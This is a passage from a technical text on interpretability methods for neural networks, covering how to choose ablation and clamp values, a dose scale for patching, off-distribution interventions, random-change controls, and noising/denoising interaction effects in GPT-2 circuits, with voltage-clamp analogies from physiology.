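Extending the method to attention means explaining the scores that precede the softmax. Each score depends on a product of a query and a key, so its natural units are pairs of features, one at each position. In an induction head, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a feature for some token at the current position should match a feature for "the previous token was that one" at the earlier position. Such pairs would supply the missing step in the "Aunt Sally" graph. But with a hundred active features at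 each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every two tokens. Several heads may also contribute to the same behavior, in which case one head's pairs would explain only part of it. The softmax also makes each attention weight depend on all the scores, so explaining one score doesn't fully explain the corresponding weight.

Another way to limit the damage is to use frozen factors only for the search. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) froze attention weights, normalisation factors and part of each MLP neuron's response to rank the neurons of Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, on a task of choosing between singular and plural verbs. They then tested the top-ranked neurons with nothing frozen. When the other neurons were set to their averages, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the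 right verb. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed nearly all of that preference. The second result is more reassuring, because a backup like *b* that the frozen ranking had missed could have taken over.

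## Choosing the value to hold a component at

After deciding which components may respond to a clamp, an experimenter still has to choose the clamp's value. Removing a head always means replacing its output with some other value, and zero is only one of the possible values. The choice can change the measured damage severalfold. On indirect object identification, clamping the median component of GPT-2 small to zero does about nine times as much damage as clamping it to the least harmful constant.

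Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a clamp does damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing occurs when the new value adds false information. Later components may then respond as they would to a different prompt, or they may receive a contradictory mixture of information that never occurred in training. Someone who wants to know how much a component matters usually wants the effect of deletion alone, but the measured effect includes both.

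| Value | What it removes | What it may add by accident | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component wrote, including any constant part | An output that later components rarely receive | The component normally rests near zero, or someone plans to delete it |
| Average over a dataset | Whatever varies between prompts | A compromise that matches no real prompt | No matched prompt exists, and the values cluster around one average |
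| Value from another prompt | This prompt's information | The other prompt's information | The experimenter can average over many other prompts |
| Matched counterfactual value | Only what differs between the two prompts | The altered detail, such as a wrong name | The question is about one specific difference |
| Optimised constant | Whatever varies between prompts | As little as the optimisation can achieve | Ranking components by how much a task needs them |
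| Multiple of a feature's maximum | Little or nothing | Far more of the feature than any text produces | Testing whether the feature can cause a behaviour at all |

### A scale for clamp values

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these values on one scale. For a component whose activity is a single number, such as a neuron, a clamp at the value *v* has the dose

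*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

where *m* is the midpoint of the clean and counterfactual values and Δ is the counterfactual value minus the clean value. The clean value always has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0 and the counterfactual value −1.

Suppose a neuron's clean value is 4 and its counterfactual value is 2. Then *m* is 3 and Δ is −2, so a clamp at zero has a dose of 2(3 − 0)/(−2) = −3.

| Clamp | Value | Dose |
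|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 4 | +1 |
| Midpoint | 3 | 0 |
| Counterfactual value | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 |

Clamping the component at zero moves it twice as far from its clean value as clamping it at the counterfactual value does, and in the same direction. The value that favours neither prompt is 3, so the zero clamp doesn't switch the signal off, though an experimenter might describe it that way.

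The formula is undefined when the two prompts give the component the same value. It also applies only to a single number, whereas a head writes a vector. The clean and counterfactual vectors still define a line, but most other vectors, usually including the zero vector, are not on it, so a dose only partly describes them. Ahmad and colleagues avoid this problem by clamping single neurons and other fixed directions.

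### Zero, averages and values from other prompts

Zero works better than one might expect because many components usually have values near it. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, looked at the individual numbers that heads compute before writing to the stream. Most were distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, but a minority had peaks elsewhere, and some had two peaks. For a number with two peaks, the average may fall between them, at a value the number seldom takes.

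They then clamped a random half of these numbers in four models and measured accuracy. Mistral 7B, a language model, predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time when intact. Its accuracy fell to 48% when the clamped numbers were held at zero, 50% when each was held at its average and 51% when each was held at its most common value. Accuracy fell much further, to between 18% and 27%, when the values came from other inputs, which were random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model. The generated text did the most damage, so the harm did not come only from nonsensical inputs. The best value varied between models, and in an image model the differences between zero, average and most common value were not significant.

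Clamping to the average over a balanced set of prompts gives doses that average near 0, but the dose for a particular pair can be large. If a neuron's clean value is 4, its counterfactual value 3.8 and its dataset average 3.5, the dose is 2(3.9 − 3.5)/(−0.2) = −4. The formula divides by the difference between the neuron's values on the two prompts, so pairs whose values barely differ get the largest doses. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, doses from average clamps reached a magnitude of 5.1. An unbalanced reference set also shifts the average dose, which is +0.5 if three-quarters of the set's prompts are of the same kind as the clean prompt.

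On a task with two kinds of prompt, holding the component at its value from another prompt gives a dose near +1 or −1. A donor prompt of the same kind as the prompt being run gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, and one of the opposite kind gives a dose near −1, which is a full swap. The doses again average about 0, but hardly any single run is near 0. The average effect of the two kinds of run equals the effect at a dose of 0 only if the output changes in proportion to the dose.

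### Matched counterfactuals and optimised constants

A matched counterfactual value keeps everything the two prompts share. In the running example, the prompt about Alice, Tom and Peter has the same grammar as the one about Mary and John, so a head's output from it should fit reasonably well into the clean run. But the substituted value still carries part of the head's information about the original prompt. The experimenter also has to construct a suitable counterfactual prompt for every original, and for a broad behaviour such as writing fluent prose, it is unclear what the counterfactual should be.

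Li and Janson's alternative is to search for the constant that does the least harm:

*a*\* = the value *a* that minimises the average loss over prompts when the component is clamped at *a*

The loss measures how far the clamped model's predictions move from the original model's. Because *a*\* is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any of them. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower expected loss. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses for the values it might take, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. Zero and *a*\* delete the same information, so when zero gives a higher loss, the extra loss must come from the choice of zero.

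Li and Janson compared six replacements for the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification:

| Value | Rank correlation with matched counterfactual | Harm from the optimised constant, as a share of harm from this value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Another prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Average over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
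| Optimised constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Matched counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

*The shares are for the median component.*

For the median component, about two-thirds of the harm from clamping it at its average value was due to spoofing. The correlations also suggest that clamping components at zero gives a poor ranking of them and inflates their effects.

Researchers find the constant by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the average and adjusts the value for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate prompts has not improved for 150 steps. It minimises the ordinary prediction error on the task, whereas Li and Janson minimise the departure from the original model, so the two constants can differ. Neither search restricts the constant to values that the component naturally takes, and even the best constant may carry some misleading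 information.

### Multiples of a feature's activity

Feature steering usually sets a feature well above its normal activity to see whether a related behaviour appears. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. If a feature is inactive on the clean prompt and has a value of 2 on the counterfactual prompt, clamping it at 30 gives a dose of 2(1 − 30)/2 = −29.

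If the model starts to write about the feature's apparent subject when the feature is held at 30, the experiment shows that the feature can cause that behaviour, but not how much it contributes at a value of 2. The response may have levelled off long before 30, or the large vector may have disrupted something unrelated. This vector also shrinks every other component's share of the logits through the final normalisation.

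### What a series of values adds

Suppose that an experimenter clamps two neurons at their counterfactual values and each clamp lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1. The neurons could still work differently:

| Dose | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference with neuron A clamped | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Logit difference with neuron B clamped | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

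*Illustrative values.*

Neuron A has a graded effect, while neuron B acts through something like a switch. A series of clamps at different values can distinguish them, but a single clamp at −1 or a zero clamp at −3 cannot. This is why Ahmad and colleagues used a series to study how later components offset a clamp. A series also shows whether the distance of the clamp affects how strongly components interact.

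Physiologists use families of voltage steps for the same reason. In *The Dual Effect of Membrane Potential on Sodium Conductance*, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) studied how voltage inactivates sodium channels. They held the fibre at a first voltage, then stepped it to a test voltage 44 mV above rest and measured the sodium current. Holding the first voltage at 8 mV above rest for more than 20 milliseconds reduced the test current by about 40%, although the first step itself produced no appreciable inward current.

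That one result leaves open whether a larger first step would do more, and whether the channels were fully available at rest. So Hodgkin and Huxley varied the first voltage from 46 mV below rest to 29 mV above it. The test current ranged from 1.3 mA/cm² down to about 0.03 mA/cm², and the results followed a smooth S-shaped curve that flattened at both ends:

available fraction = 1 / (1 + e<sup>(*v* − 2.5)/7</sup>)

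Here *v* is the first voltage in millivolts above rest. At rest the formula gives 0.59, so about 40% of the sodium system is already inactivated. They could find this only because the series went far enough below rest to reach the maximum current.

### Values that the network never produces

A clamp can create an unnatural state even if each value in that state is ordinary on its own. Suppose two numbers in a network's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the second number from the second prompt into the first gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem.

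They also measured the problem in language models for three ways of altering activations: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace. For each, they calculated the average distance the altered activations would have to move to match the natural ones. This distance was larger than the one they calculated between natural activations.

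Such a departure may be harmless. If the next step multiplies the activations by a matrix *W*, and the unnatural part *u* satisfies *Wu* = 0, the result is the same with or without it. But an unnatural part can also switch on a route that the network never uses. Grant and colleagues built a small example that takes four numbers, *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>4</sub>, and feeds them to three units. Each unit outputs zero if its sum is negative:

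unit 1 = max(0, 0.75*h*<sub>1</sub> + 0.25*h*<sub>2</sub> + 0.5*h*<sub>4</sub> − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, *h*<sub>2</sub> − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>3</sub> − *h*<sub>4</sub>)

The network adds the three outputs and assigns the input to class A if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural activations. An experimenter tries to turn class B into class A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

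| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B activation, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B activation, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds both times, but the first success comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. The experimenter would wrongly count it as evidence about how the network recognises class A. Averages do not help here, because the average of the two class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), gives a total of zero, so the network would not assign it to class A.

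A hidden route can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context number to the network. After the first shifted activation, the output was still A when the context number was below 0.75, but became C above that. On natural inputs, C can win only when the number exceeds 1. Tests that used only context numbers below 0.75 would have missed the problem.

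They recommend reporting how far the altered activations depart from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts. Checking which units switch on only under the intervention would have caught both problems in the example. An experimenter who learns the subspace to patch can also train it to keep the patched activations close to natural ones with the same meaning. On an artificial task with ten classes, this training reduced the measured departure from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned subspaces also transferred better to classes outside the training set. A smaller departure makes hidden routes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

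### Random changes of the same size

Holding a component at even a fairly natural value shifts the residual stream, and some places in a network may be sensitive to any shift. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested how much of an ablation's damage this sensitivity explains. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which scan the image patches in order and carry a running summary. The smallest version has six blocks of each kind and classifies 82.2% of the test images correctly.

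Kousar and Zia clamped each block's output at its average, which adds a vector to the stream equal to the average minus the actual output. As a control, they added the same vector with its numbers shuffled. The shuffled vector had the same size and entered at the same place, but had no relation to what the block computed. They used ten different shuffles for each block and tested every version on 50,000 images.

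Clamping the first attention block of one stage lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than clamping any other block, so an ordinary analysis would rank it as the most important. But its shuffled controls lowered accuracy more, by 1.29 points. Clamping did significantly more damage than the controls in only one of the 12 blocks, where it lowered accuracy by 0.23 points and the controls lowered it by 0.04. Averaged over all blocks, the difference between real and shuffled damage was between −0.044 and +0.016 points, with 90% confidence.

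The shuffling control can detect an effect of content when one exists. In two image models that use only attention, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, real ablations did up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more damage than shuffled ones. Part of the contrast with MambaVision arises because single blocks matter so little in that model. The average damage there was 0.34 points, compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T. Kousar and Zia therefore also divided the content effect by the damage, so that a score of 0 means the shuffles reproduce all the damage. MambaVision scored 0.20, close to Swin-T's 0.24 and far below DeiT-Small's 0.91.

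A shuffled vector can be unnatural too, because it may put large numbers in positions that normally hold small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffling lowered the score by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second control that flips the signs of randomly chosen numbers without changing their sizes or positions. For MambaVision, its results were similar to those from shuffling.

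Together, the attention blocks evidently carry useful content that ablating them one at a time does not reveal. Clamping all six at once caused a drop of 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled changes that kept the blocks' vectors aligned with one another.

The data used to compute the average also matter. When Kousar and Zia enlarged the images and recalculated the averages for them, real ablations did 0.23 points more damage than the shuffled controls. When they kept the averages from the original images, the difference disappeared, because both the real and the shuffled changes included the same kind of mismatch.

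To apply the control to a head in GPT-2 small, the experimenter subtracts the head's clean output from the replacement, shuffles the 768 numbers in the difference, and adds the result to the clean output. The fall of 1.21 in the logit difference for S-inhibition head 8.6 would mean little if ten shuffled changes also produced falls of about 1.2.

### Replaying the cell's own waveform

Physiologists have a method that avoids artificial voltages. In the action-potential clamp, they record an action potential from a free cell and then use the recording as the command voltage for the same cell. *Exploring the Coordination of Cardiac Ion Channels With Action Potential Clamp Technique* describes the procedure for heart muscle:

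1. Record the cell's action potential with the voltage free.
2. Replay it through the clamp. The amplifier should need to supply almost no current, because the cell's own channels already produce this waveform.
3. Block one kind of channel. The amplifier now has to supply the missing current.
4. Subtract the second record from the first to obtain the current that the blocked channels normally carry during the action potential.

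The record in step 2 should be nearly flat. If it has bumps, the cell has changed since the recording or the clamp is faulty. The equivalent check for a network is to clamp a component at its own clean value, which should leave the output unchanged except for rounding. Kousar and Zia ran this kind of check and got identical predictions.

Replaying a natural waveform can reveal differences that voltage steps miss. In dog heart muscle cells, ordinary voltage steps showed no significant difference between the calcium currents of the heart's outer and inner layers. With replayed action potentials, the current in the outer cells had a second peak that was absent in the inner cells. The waveform's shape matters because channel gating depends on how the voltage changes over time as well as on its value, as *Canine Myocytes Represent a Good Model for Human Ventricular Cells* notes.

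Some experimenters replay a standard action potential instead, to reduce the variation between cells. This resembles clamping at a dataset average and has a similar drawback. A standard waveform fits no cell exactly, so the record in step 2 is no longer flat and a deteriorating cell is harder to notice. In dog heart cells, raising the waveform's plateau by even a few millivolts can substantially increase potassium currents.

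The closest equivalent in a transformer is to hold the later components at their clean values while changing one earlier component. Each held value is natural, but the combination may not be, just as an unclamped cell with one kind of channel blocked would not produce its usual action potential. A replayed waveform also shows only what happens along that one path. *A Novel Method for the Description of Voltage-Gated Ionic Currents* combines steps and replay by applying a recorded action potential to models of sodium and potassium currents that other researchers had built from voltage steps. The potassium model did not match the current measured during replay, and a different equation for the driving force resolved the discrepancy.

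### Steps far outside normal firing

Even if natural values are safer, unnatural ones can be useful, as Hodgkin and Huxley's inactivation experiments show. A first voltage 46 mV below rest is about −111 mV, well below the potassium equilibrium potential of about −77 mV, so the fibre's own ionic currents could never take it there. Hodgkin and Huxley needed such voltages to find the maximum sodium current.

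The result also helped to explain why sodium currents at ordinary voltages were unexpectedly large in the low-sodium solutions. According to the inactivation curve, making the resting potential 4 mV more negative would increase the available fraction by 22% in a fresh fibre (0.6 to 0.73) and by 48% in a worn one (0.25 to 0.37).

Several things made the extreme voltages safe to use. The channels respond to a single number, the voltage, so −111 mV lies on the same line as the voltages of normal firing and cannot be an impossible combination like the point outside the circle. The series also followed a smooth curve that levelled off, with no sign of a new process at the extremes. Hodgkin and Huxley measured the sodium current at the same test step each time, not at the extreme voltage, and compared it with the current from test steps that had no first step. This comparison would have revealed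 a damaged fibre.

They also ran a second experiment that needed no extreme voltages. They applied two brief steps of 44 mV, varied the gap between them, and watched the second sodium current recover as the gap grew. The recovery had a time constant of about 12 milliseconds, reasonably close to the 8 to 10 milliseconds they estimated from the first method. They called the first method's measurements of inactivation's time course somewhat doubtful for first steps of more than about 15 mV above rest, because sodium current might already be flowing before the test.

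A network makes one of these precautions unnecessary, since a clamp cannot damage the weights and every pass starts afresh. But the most important condition is often not met, because even clamping a single neuron changes a vector that many later components read together with the rest of the stream, and an extreme value can activate units that normally stay at zero. Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses of later components were nearly linear between doses of +1 and −1 but levelled off beyond −1, so a line fitted to the natural range is inaccurate outside it.

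An experimenter who uses a zero clamp at a dose of −3 should therefore also take readings at several doses between +1 and −1, and look for units that are inactive in both natural runs but active under the clamp. If such units appear at −3 and account for much of the change in the logit difference, the experimenter should keep only the readings between +1 and −1.

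## Measuring how much the components interact

A clamp at any dose measures a component's effect against only one background, the state of the rest of the network. Switching S-inhibition head 8.6 between the same two outputs changed the logit difference by 1.21 on the clean prompt but by almost nothing on the counterfactual prompt. The difference between two such changes measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the network, and an experimenter can calculate it for any component from four runs.

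### Four runs and two small networks

The experimenter runs the clean prompt and the counterfactual prompt untouched, then runs each again with the component's output from the other. Writing Y for the logit difference,

noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean with the counterfactual component)

denoising effect = Y(counterfactual with the clean component) − Y(counterfactual)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the interaction between the component and everything else that differs between the two prompts:

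INT = Y(clean) − Y(counterfactual with the clean component) − Y(clean with the counterfactual component) + Y(counterfactual)

It follows that

noising effect = denoising effect + INT

Two small networks show what the sign means. Let *a* be the component and *b* the rest of the network. Both *a* and *b* are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt.

| Run | *a* | *b* | *y* = *a*·*b* | *y* = max(*a*, *b*) |
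|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual with the clean *a* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean with the counterfactual *a* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Noising effect of *a*** | | | 1 | 0 |
| **Denoising effect of *a*** | | | 0 | 1 |
| **INT** | | | +1 | −1 |

The product is zero unless both parts are present, so removing *a* reduces the output to zero and restoring *a* alone leaves it there. Sodium conductance works this way, because *m*³*h* is zero if either *m* or *h* is zero. With the maximum, either part is enough to produce the full output, so removing *a* changes nothing and restoring *a* alone brings back the full output. If the output were *a* + *b*, as with sodium and potassium currents at a fixed voltage, both effects would be 1 and INT would be 0.

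Head 8.6 is useful only when the name movers have the right names to copy. It resembles the product, with an INT of +1.24. Name mover 9.9 is closer to the maximum. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that its clean output raised the logit difference by 2.575 on the prompt with unrelated names, more than any other head's. Removing that output from the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranks twelfth among the heads, so INT is −2.281.

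### VanderWeele's decomposition and its names

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele published this decomposition in 2013, for treatments that act partly through an intermediate variable, or mediator. In a network the prompt corresponds to the treatment and the component to the mediator. The other routes from the prompt to the output form the bypass, which includes the residual stream and the other heads in the component's layer. The whole difference between the two prompts then splits into three parts:

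Y(clean) − Y(counterfactual) = denoising effect of the component + denoising effect of the bypass + INT

For the product, this gives 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, and for the maximum, 1 = 1 + 1 − 1. VanderWeele calls INT "mediated interaction", and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes it with the same four terms.

Older accounts divided the difference into two parts, direct and indirect, so they had to include the interaction in one of them. De Stavola (2014) explains in *Multiple Mediators* that one convention assigns it to the indirect effect and the other to the direct effect. Researchers make the same choice in a patching study when they use noising, which assigns the interaction to the component, or denoising, which assigns it to the bypass.

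The same name can refer to different effects in different papers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the "natural indirect effect" and the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect". But Judea Pearl's 2001 definition of the natural indirect effect holds the treatment at its baseline value, which makes it their pure indirect effect. Papers also differ in which run they treat as the baseline, so someone comparing two published "natural indirect effects" should check which output went into which run.

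### Curvature and distance

How large INT is depends on the prompts as well as on the network. Let δ<sub>M</sub> be the difference between the component's clean and counterfactual outputs, and δ<sub>B</sub> the corresponding difference in the bypass. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ<sub>M</sub><sup>T</sup> *H* δ<sub>B</sub>

where *H* is a matrix of second derivatives, which describe how sharply the output curves as the residual stream changes. The formula uses the average of this matrix over the region between the four runs. INT can therefore be no larger than the length of δ<sub>M</sub>, times the length of δ<sub>B</sub>, times the greatest curvature in that region.

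Suppose the output is (*m* + *r*)², where *m* comes from the component and *r* from the bypass. The second derivative is 2 everywhere. If *m* is 1 and *r* is 3 on the clean prompt, and both are 0 on the counterfactual prompt, the four runs give 16, 1, 9 and 0. INT is 16 − 1 − 9 + 0 = 6, which equals the change in *m* (1) times the second derivative (2) times the change in *r* (3). Halving the change in *m* halves INT to 3.

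INT is zero if the component or its bypass is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if their effects on the output add, as they do when the later layers respond linearly. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved the patched output of six heads in steps from its clean value to its counterfactual value, and INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

They also ranked all the attention heads on several tasks, once by noising and once by denoising, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

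| Task in GPT-2 small | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of subject and verb | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification | Swapped names | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | A year's last two digits, replaced by 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object identification | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In the greater-than task, the model has to continue a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The correlation on this task fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, and with unrelated names it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. In those models, which heads rank as most important depends mostly on whether the experimenter used noising or denoising.

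These figures help explain why interaction attracted little attention. When Jesse Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in 2020, they found nearly equal noising and denoising effects and assumed there was no interaction. Their prompts differed by a single pronoun, so δ<sub>M</sub> and δ<sub>B</sub> were probably small.

The problem is also easy to miss in a common kind of test model. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, which gives researchers a network whose mechanism they already know. It stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so effects mostly add. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no measurable INT in 99 of 129 such programs. A method for finding important components could therefore do well on these networks and still fail on a trained one.

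An experimenter could keep INT small by choosing very similar prompts, but would miss some components. Almost all of the noising effect of induction head 5.5 comes from INT, so the head goes undetected when the counterfactual prompt only swaps the names.

### Heads that one measure misses

The values for individual heads in indirect object identification fall into a few patterns. Vaidvanathan and colleagues averaged these over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with unrelated names in the counterfactual:

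| Head | Role | Denoising effect | INT | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.6, a name mover, has the second-largest denoising effect, but removing it from the clean run improves the logit difference by 0.473. An experimenter who ranked heads by noising alone would put it 142nd out of 144 and might conclude that it harms the task.

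Ranking by denoising has a different fault in that it misses eight of the nine heads that detect or help to detect the repeated name. Only head 5.5 makes the top 26, whereas all nine do when ranked by noising. The heads' clean outputs carry information about a repeated "John", which does not help a network processing a sentence about Alice, Tom and Peter.

The averages are precise because there are so many prompts, but results vary widely from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the average effect, so a value of INT from one pair of prompts could easily have the wrong sign.

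### Interactions between groups

INT treats the rest of the network as a single block. To find out whether two particular components interact, the experimenter clamps each alone and then both together:

cross-interaction = joint effect − sum of the separate effects

All three effects here are measured as drops from the clean run, so the cross-interaction has the opposite sign to INT. For *y* = *a*·*b*, each clamp alone lowers the output by 1 and both together also lower it by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. For the maximum, neither clamp alone changes the output, but both together lower it by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. Poleg-Polsky and Diamond made the same comparison when they checked whether the currents from two kinds of synapse added linearly.

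The largest example in GPT-2 small concerns the whole circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues held sets of heads at their counterfactual outputs:

| Heads clamped | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Clamping every head lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from clamping only the circuit, and the drop was smaller for 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was working, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was clamped, because those heads then pushed the output toward the wrong name. Measured as drops, these effects are 1.44 and −1.08, so the cross-interaction is −2.52. Dividing 4.75 by 3.68 would attribute about 129% of the effect to the circuit, so percentages of this kind are unreliable when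 the cross-interaction is large.

Clamping two components together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the greater-than task, clamping MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and clamping MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Clamping both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each layer evidently compensates for part of the other's loss, so scoring them one at a time understates their joint importance. MLP 0 had negative cross-interactions with each of the next three MLPs, as one would expect if they rely on its output.

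The S-inhibition heads had negative cross-interactions in all 36 of their pairings with the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. The strongest was −0.503, between heads 8.6 and 5.5. All eight of their pairings with the two negative name movers had positive cross-interactions. When head 8.6 was disabled, the harm from negative name mover 10.7 fell from 1.25 to 0.62. Heads 5.5 and 10.7 both have a positive INT, so the pairwise measurements were needed to show that their interactions with head 8.6 have opposite signs.

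Backup heads are another source of cross-interaction. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the right and wrong names by 0.28. Removing the name movers and the eight backup heads together lowered it by 1.30, while the effects of removing each of the eleven heads separately added up to only 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the combined effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects, so the excess is probably not due simply to the number of heads removed.

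A complete account would also need to include interactions among three or more components that don't appear in any pair. A group of *n* components has 2<sup>*n*</sup> − *n* − 1 possible interactions, or about 67 million for the 26 heads of this circuit. Testing them all is impractical even in a small model and would be hopeless in a current one.

### Interaction as information

Despite this drawback, Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue against treating interaction as contamination and looking for an estimate without it. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who object to the habit of treating mediated interaction as a statistical nuisance. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* uses three hypothetical medical cases to show that such interaction can be informative.

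In a study of alcohol and infection with the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, drinking appeared to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones. An average over both groups would not describe either group, and removing the interaction would discard the most interesting finding. Similarly, the two effects of head 8.6 are more informative together than any single corrected figure, because they indicate that the head depends on something present only in the clean run.

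INT seems well supported as a warning that a ranking by either measure may leave out part of the mechanism, since a large value means the component's effect depends on the prompt. Using INT to infer what a component does is harder. The values could be interpreted in this circuit because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by other means, including removing heads in groups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues acknowledge that an interaction value may mix several relationships when a function is spread over many components, and that INT can guide a search through combinations but cannot replace one.

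### What patching one component at a time can miss

Researchers explaining a circuit usually reuse measurements of a component after other parts of the network have changed. For example, if patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5, they may assume that the head still contributes 0.5 after an upstream component has changed. Kadu and colleagues asked whether the usual experiments could show that this assumption is false.

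Suppose a network has an earlier component A and a later component B, each summarised by one number, *a* and *b*. Both numbers are 0 in the clean run, and *b* normally settles at *a*/2. Two rival hypotheses about the output *y* are *y* = *b* and *y* = *b* + *a*(*b* − *a*/2).

| Experiment | *a* | *b* | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A and let B recompute | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
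| Patch B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A and hold B clean | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Patch both | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

*Illustrative values.*

The extra term is zero whenever *a* is zero or B takes the value it normally would. One of these conditions always holds when the experimenter patches one component at a time and lets the rest recompute, no matter how many values they try. The hypotheses therefore predict the same results for all of these experiments, but different results when both components change.

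This gap widens with more components. A cubic formula in two variables has ten coefficients, and Kadu and colleagues show that single patches can fix only seven independent combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components, single patches fix 16 out of 56 and leave 71.4% undetermined. These figures assume that each component responds linearly to earlier ones. If B instead responds through a simple normalisation, only terms of degree five or higher can go undetected, and with a simple softmax no polynomial term can go completely undetected.

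In trained networks, the blind spot is only partial. In the 185 runs with pairs of attention layers, which covered five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, B's recomputed values scattered around the fitted line. Single patches could therefore in principle detect every cubic term, but the evidence was often weak. For each run, Kadu and colleagues estimated the extra term from the recorded activations and compared its mean square under the two kinds of patching. In 171 runs, the mean square was more than ten times larger when both layers were patched. In 180 runs, the ratio of the two mean squares exceeded the ratios for 95% of randomly chosen terms.

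This result shows how visible such an interaction would be, but it doesn't show that the networks contain one. Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after inspecting the data, and many of the runs shared prompts. They also found that the comparison is sensitive to the range of clamp values. The single patches covered doses from +2 to −2, while the first set of joint patches used only a dose of −1. In 105 runs, joint patching seemed weaker than single patching for at least one kind of term. When both designs used the same doses, the number fell to 9.

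### The four-point test

The remedy is to run the two missing experiments, in which A changes while B is held, once at its clean output and once at a replacement. Kadu and colleagues combine them with two runs in which A stays clean:

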